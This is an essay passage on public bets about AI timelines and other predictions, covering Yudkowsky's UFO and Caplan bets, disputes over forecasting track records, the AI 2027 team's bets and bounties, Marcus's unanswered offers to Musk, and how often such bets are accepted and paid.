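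Yudkowsky's largest known stake is on UFOs. In June 2023 the LessWrong user RatsWrongAboutUAP offered to pay people immediately in return for a promise to pay back a much larger sum if the forum's users came to believe within five years that some UFOs had an extraordinary explanation, such as aliens or time travel. Yudkowsky took $1,000 against a promise of $150,000, a bet worth taking only if he was at least about 99.3% sure of winning. He excluded any UFO first seen after 19 July 2023, in case a secret AI project built one. He said $150,000 was as much as he cared to stake at his level of wealth, and that he would take no more bets at such extreme odds. The other user paid nine people a total of $4,864 and trusted them to pay in 2028 if they lost.

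### Boasting without a record

In spring 2022 forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their estimated date for a weak form of AGI by several years, and then again a month later. Yudkowsky mocked them on Twitter for changing their minds in "excruciatingly predictable directions". Jotto999 (2022) answered in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record to boast about. A real record consists of predictions made in advance, with probabilities attached, in wording clear enough for others to agree on the result, and in sufficient numbers to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a pundit who always warns of a recession, won't say when, and takes credit whenever the stock market falls.

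Yudkowsky had said he did not publish dates because he thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking, feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions, and worried about the effect on people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that telling people they are doomed does little to protect their mental health. But he also praised Yudkowsky for betting with Caplan, and added a note crediting his agreement with Christiano.

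Kokotajlo thought the charge was unfair because Yudkowsky had claimed to reason better than the forecasters but had never claimed a better record. Jotto999 accepted part of this and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo said he too believed his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast. He admitted that he had hardly any record, and thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

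Yudkowsky defended himself by pointing to his first tweet, in which he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years. He said this implied that it would move again, and it did so within a month. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, replied that if the forecast had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A user called artifex objected that the forecast moved so much that a five-year drop at some point in three years was likely anyway, and put the chance of another at 80%. If the drop happened, even someone who had been certain of it would earn only 1.25 times as much credit as a forecaster who had given it 80%. The forecast soon proved as volatile as artifex had suggested. Its median date moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later returned to March 2038.

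Yudkowsky had also claimed to have done better than Hanson in their 2008 debate about whether a small group's AI could suddenly overtake the world. The claim is partly right, because Hanson had predicted that AI able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, would come well before AI able to use ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened with language models. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's overall view had held up better than Hanson's, but that a handful of people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely in 2022 than in 2008, because AI projects now cost billions. Jotto999 wanted clear terms in advance because two careful readers can score such a debate differently.

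Jotto999 was right that Yudkowsky had no meaningful record, but nearly everyone else in the table lacks one too. A later reviewer of the post complained that it focused too much on Yudkowsky when few people in the community had substantial records. Caplan has a long list of bets but publishes few probabilities. The AI Futures Project moved closer to what Jotto999 asked for by publishing *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026.

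When a reader asked why people with complex disagreements don't bet more often, Christiano replied that it had been hard even to agree on the Olympiad forecast, and that he and Yudkowsky might both lose socially from it. Opponents can use a loss against you more easily than you can gloat about a win, and a quickly written bet probably has some flaw you haven't noticed. Concern for reputation is one suggested reason for the shortage of bets. Gambling law may be another, although nobody in these exchanges blamed it.

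### The AI 2027 bets

The AI Futures Project invited critics to bet when it published AI 2027 in April 2025. It also pays bounties, according to its *About Us* page: $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A critic who tries for a bounty risks only time, so the bounties should attract people who dislike gambling.

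Many people proposed bets within weeks of the publication of AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. The first two bets that the team confirmed were announced in a round-up of reactions to the scenario.

Diego Basch bet the project $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. In the scenario, a company has built such a system by April 2027, so the project would still win if the milestone came a year and a half late.

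Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. If AI 2027 has proved at least as accurate by April 2028, Kulveit pays $800. Otherwise he receives $100. He breaks even if his chance of winning is about 89%, and the project breaks even if its chance is about 11%. Whoever wrote the round-up disagreed with Kokotajlo about the bet, called the 8:1 odds "criminal" and thought the team was giving money away to Kulveit. If the round-up hasn't reversed the stakes, a member of the team gave AI 2027 less than an 11% chance of matching the accuracy of the 2021 scenario.

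This may be less damning than it sounds, because the old essay sets a high standard. The project says it held up well, and Kokotajlo has since evaluated it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The pool of potential judges consists of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems available on the day. The judges will have to compare scenarios that cover different years and differ in detail, and the announcement gave no scoring rule.

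The team was still looking for bets, but complained that most offers were effectively bets on whether there would be an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, in 2027 or 2028. Ten $100 bets on that question would amount to one $1,000 bet. The team asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if there was an explosion. These would separate the scenario's details from its dates, much as Hanson's called-off bets separate a policy's effects from the chance of its adoption. But a critic who gives an explosion a 5% chance would be negotiating a bet that, by their own estimate, has a 95% chance of being void.

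Kokotajlo has also made a bet of his own, in which he received $1,000 and will repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. The AI researcher Ramana Kumar is the arbiter. As with Yudkowsky's century-long bet, the implied interest rate is low. If Kokotajlo invested the $1,000 at a return of 2% a year after inflation, it would cover the repayment after about five years, so the bet is very weak evidence of when he expects AGI.

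It is unclear whether the project still takes bets. The invitation was on its website in March 2026, and the project doesn't seem to have withdrawn it. But no post title on AI Futures Project's blog from December 2025 to October 2026 mentions betting.

### Marcus's offers to Musk

In 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus called Musk's record of predicting dates "spotty" and offered to bet $100,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the offer, other experts raised the total to $500,000, and Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets. Musk did not reply.

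To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass three of five tests. One was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The other four, on films, novels, code and mathematical proofs, later went into the bet between Marcus and Brundage in some form. AI can now probably pass the film, novel and proof tests, so if Musk had accepted, he would probably be about to win, three years before the deadline.

Musk made a bolder claim in 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered him $1 million that it wouldn't. Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised the stake to $10 million, and Marcus relayed that offer in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. According to Marcus, the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no answer. That October, in a post quoted by Mind Matters, Marcus said his own $1 million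 offer still stood. The AI Forecast Ledger lists Musk's prediction as a failure, so he would have lost the bet.

Musk was silent both times, although he would probably have won one bet and would have struggled to win the other, so his silence is a poor guide to whether his claims were true. Wadhwa and Marcus had argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit he was guessing. Two years later, Marcus wrote that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the 2024 bet either, because Marcus could win by finding a single intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. Refusing the bet was therefore sensible whatever Musk believed about AI in general, though he still isn't excused under Caplan's oath, since he could have refined or withdrawn the claim.

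Musk does sometimes bet. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports an account by the podcaster Sam Harris, a former friend of Musk's. Harris says that early in the pandemic, Musk bet him $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would not see 35,000 cases of Covid. At 1,000:1 odds, Musk needed a 99.9% chance of winning to break even. Harris says he wanted to raise the threshold to 3.5 million cases, and Musk told him he had lost his mind. When the country reached 35,000 deaths within weeks, Harris texted to ask whether 35,000 deaths plus 600,000 cases came to more than 35,000 cases. He says Musk never answered and the friendship ended then. Musk's representatives did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment, so Harris is the only source for the story.

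### Grilo's private approaches

After Grilo's bet with Colbourn, a reader asked him why he didn't look for a more prominent opponent. He replied that he had been messaging some prominent people who worry about AI, without success. He didn't name them, so if anyone in the table turned him down, the table doesn't show it.

At the time, Grilo was offering to bet $10,000 at even odds that superintelligent AI, as Metaculus defines it, would not arrive by the end of 2028. He suspected that people refused because they didn't really believe in short timelines. A commenter gave the better explanation that people who expect superintelligence to be a disaster may never collect their winnings. Grilo replied that they could choose a later date. He calculated that someone with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid after a win should expect to gain 8% of the stake (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4). That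 is correct, but with a 60% chance of being paid they should expect to lose 4%, and Yudkowsky would presumably put the chance of being paid even lower.

### Who bets, who accepts and who pays

At least nine of the nineteen people have agreed to some kind of bet. Eight have bet money, and seven have bet money on AI. All eight people covered by the search had made a bet, but several were already known for it, so their record doesn't show how often the others bet. The true number could be anywhere from nine to nineteen.

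How often offers are accepted is even harder to estimate, because bettors announce the offers they accept and seldom mention the others. Musk answered neither of Marcus's offers, Grilo reported no success, and the AI Futures Project confirmed two out of "many", which would be 10% if "many" meant 20 and 2% if it meant 100. Some offers succeed quickly. According to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Moll made his first proposal on 14 August 2026 and settled the main terms with MacAskill the next day.

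The record contains three debts from lost bets, only one of which is confirmed as paid. Yudkowsky paid Gwern $5 and may or may not have paid Andreassen $25. By Harris's account, Musk never responded about the $1 million. The Hugo bet may be one of the two that Yudkowsky said he lost in 2016. Three debts are far too few to give a meaningful payment rate, and none of them was about AI. The people who have conceded bets on AI for money, such as Barnett and Litt, are not on the list.

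The evidence should improve soon, because people on the list have several bets that end by 2030.

| Due | Bet | Could owe |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Marcus against Brundage | Marcus, $2,000 to charity |
| April 2028 | AI Futures Project against Kulveit | Kokotajlo's project, $100 |
| Mid-2028 | Yudkowsky on UFOs | Yudkowsky, $150,000 |
| End of 2028 | AI Futures Project against Basch | Kokotajlo's project, $100 |
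| January 2029 | Caplan against Barnett on exams | Caplan, $500 plus Barnett's prepaid $500 |
| End of 2029 | Caplan against Bauman on warming | Caplan, $333 |
| January 2030 | Yudkowsky against Caplan | Yudkowsky, $200 plus inflation |
| 2030 | Kokotajlo on AGI | Kokotajlo, $1,100 plus inflation |

The two bets that Caplan will probably lose would be the first he has had to pay.

### Stakes and means

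Most of these sums are small for the people who risk them. If Musk had $20 billion in 2020, his $1 million stake was equivalent to $5 for someone with $100,000. The $10 million offer was the same share of his wealth if he had $200 billion in 2024. Wadhwa and Marcus admitted that half a million dollars was "chump change" to Musk but said it was real money to them. Similarly, one person who considered Grilo's $10,000 bet thought it might be too small to be worth the trouble and suggested $50,000, which Grilo turned down because it was a large part of his savings.

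An offer can also be much larger than the amount the person expects to risk. Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet in 2024 and later staked $2,000 against Brundage. A prediction market gave a 93% chance that Musk would not accept, and Marcus agreed with it. If Marcus also gave himself a 1% chance of losing the bet, his expected loss from the offer was 0.07 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $700.

By the same calculation, Yudkowsky's bets may be close in size. The $150,000 he promised on UFOs is 750 times the $200 he will owe Caplan if the world survives until 2030. But if he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he will have to pay the $150,000, his expected loss is $150. If he gives the world an even chance of surviving, his expected loss to Caplan is $100.
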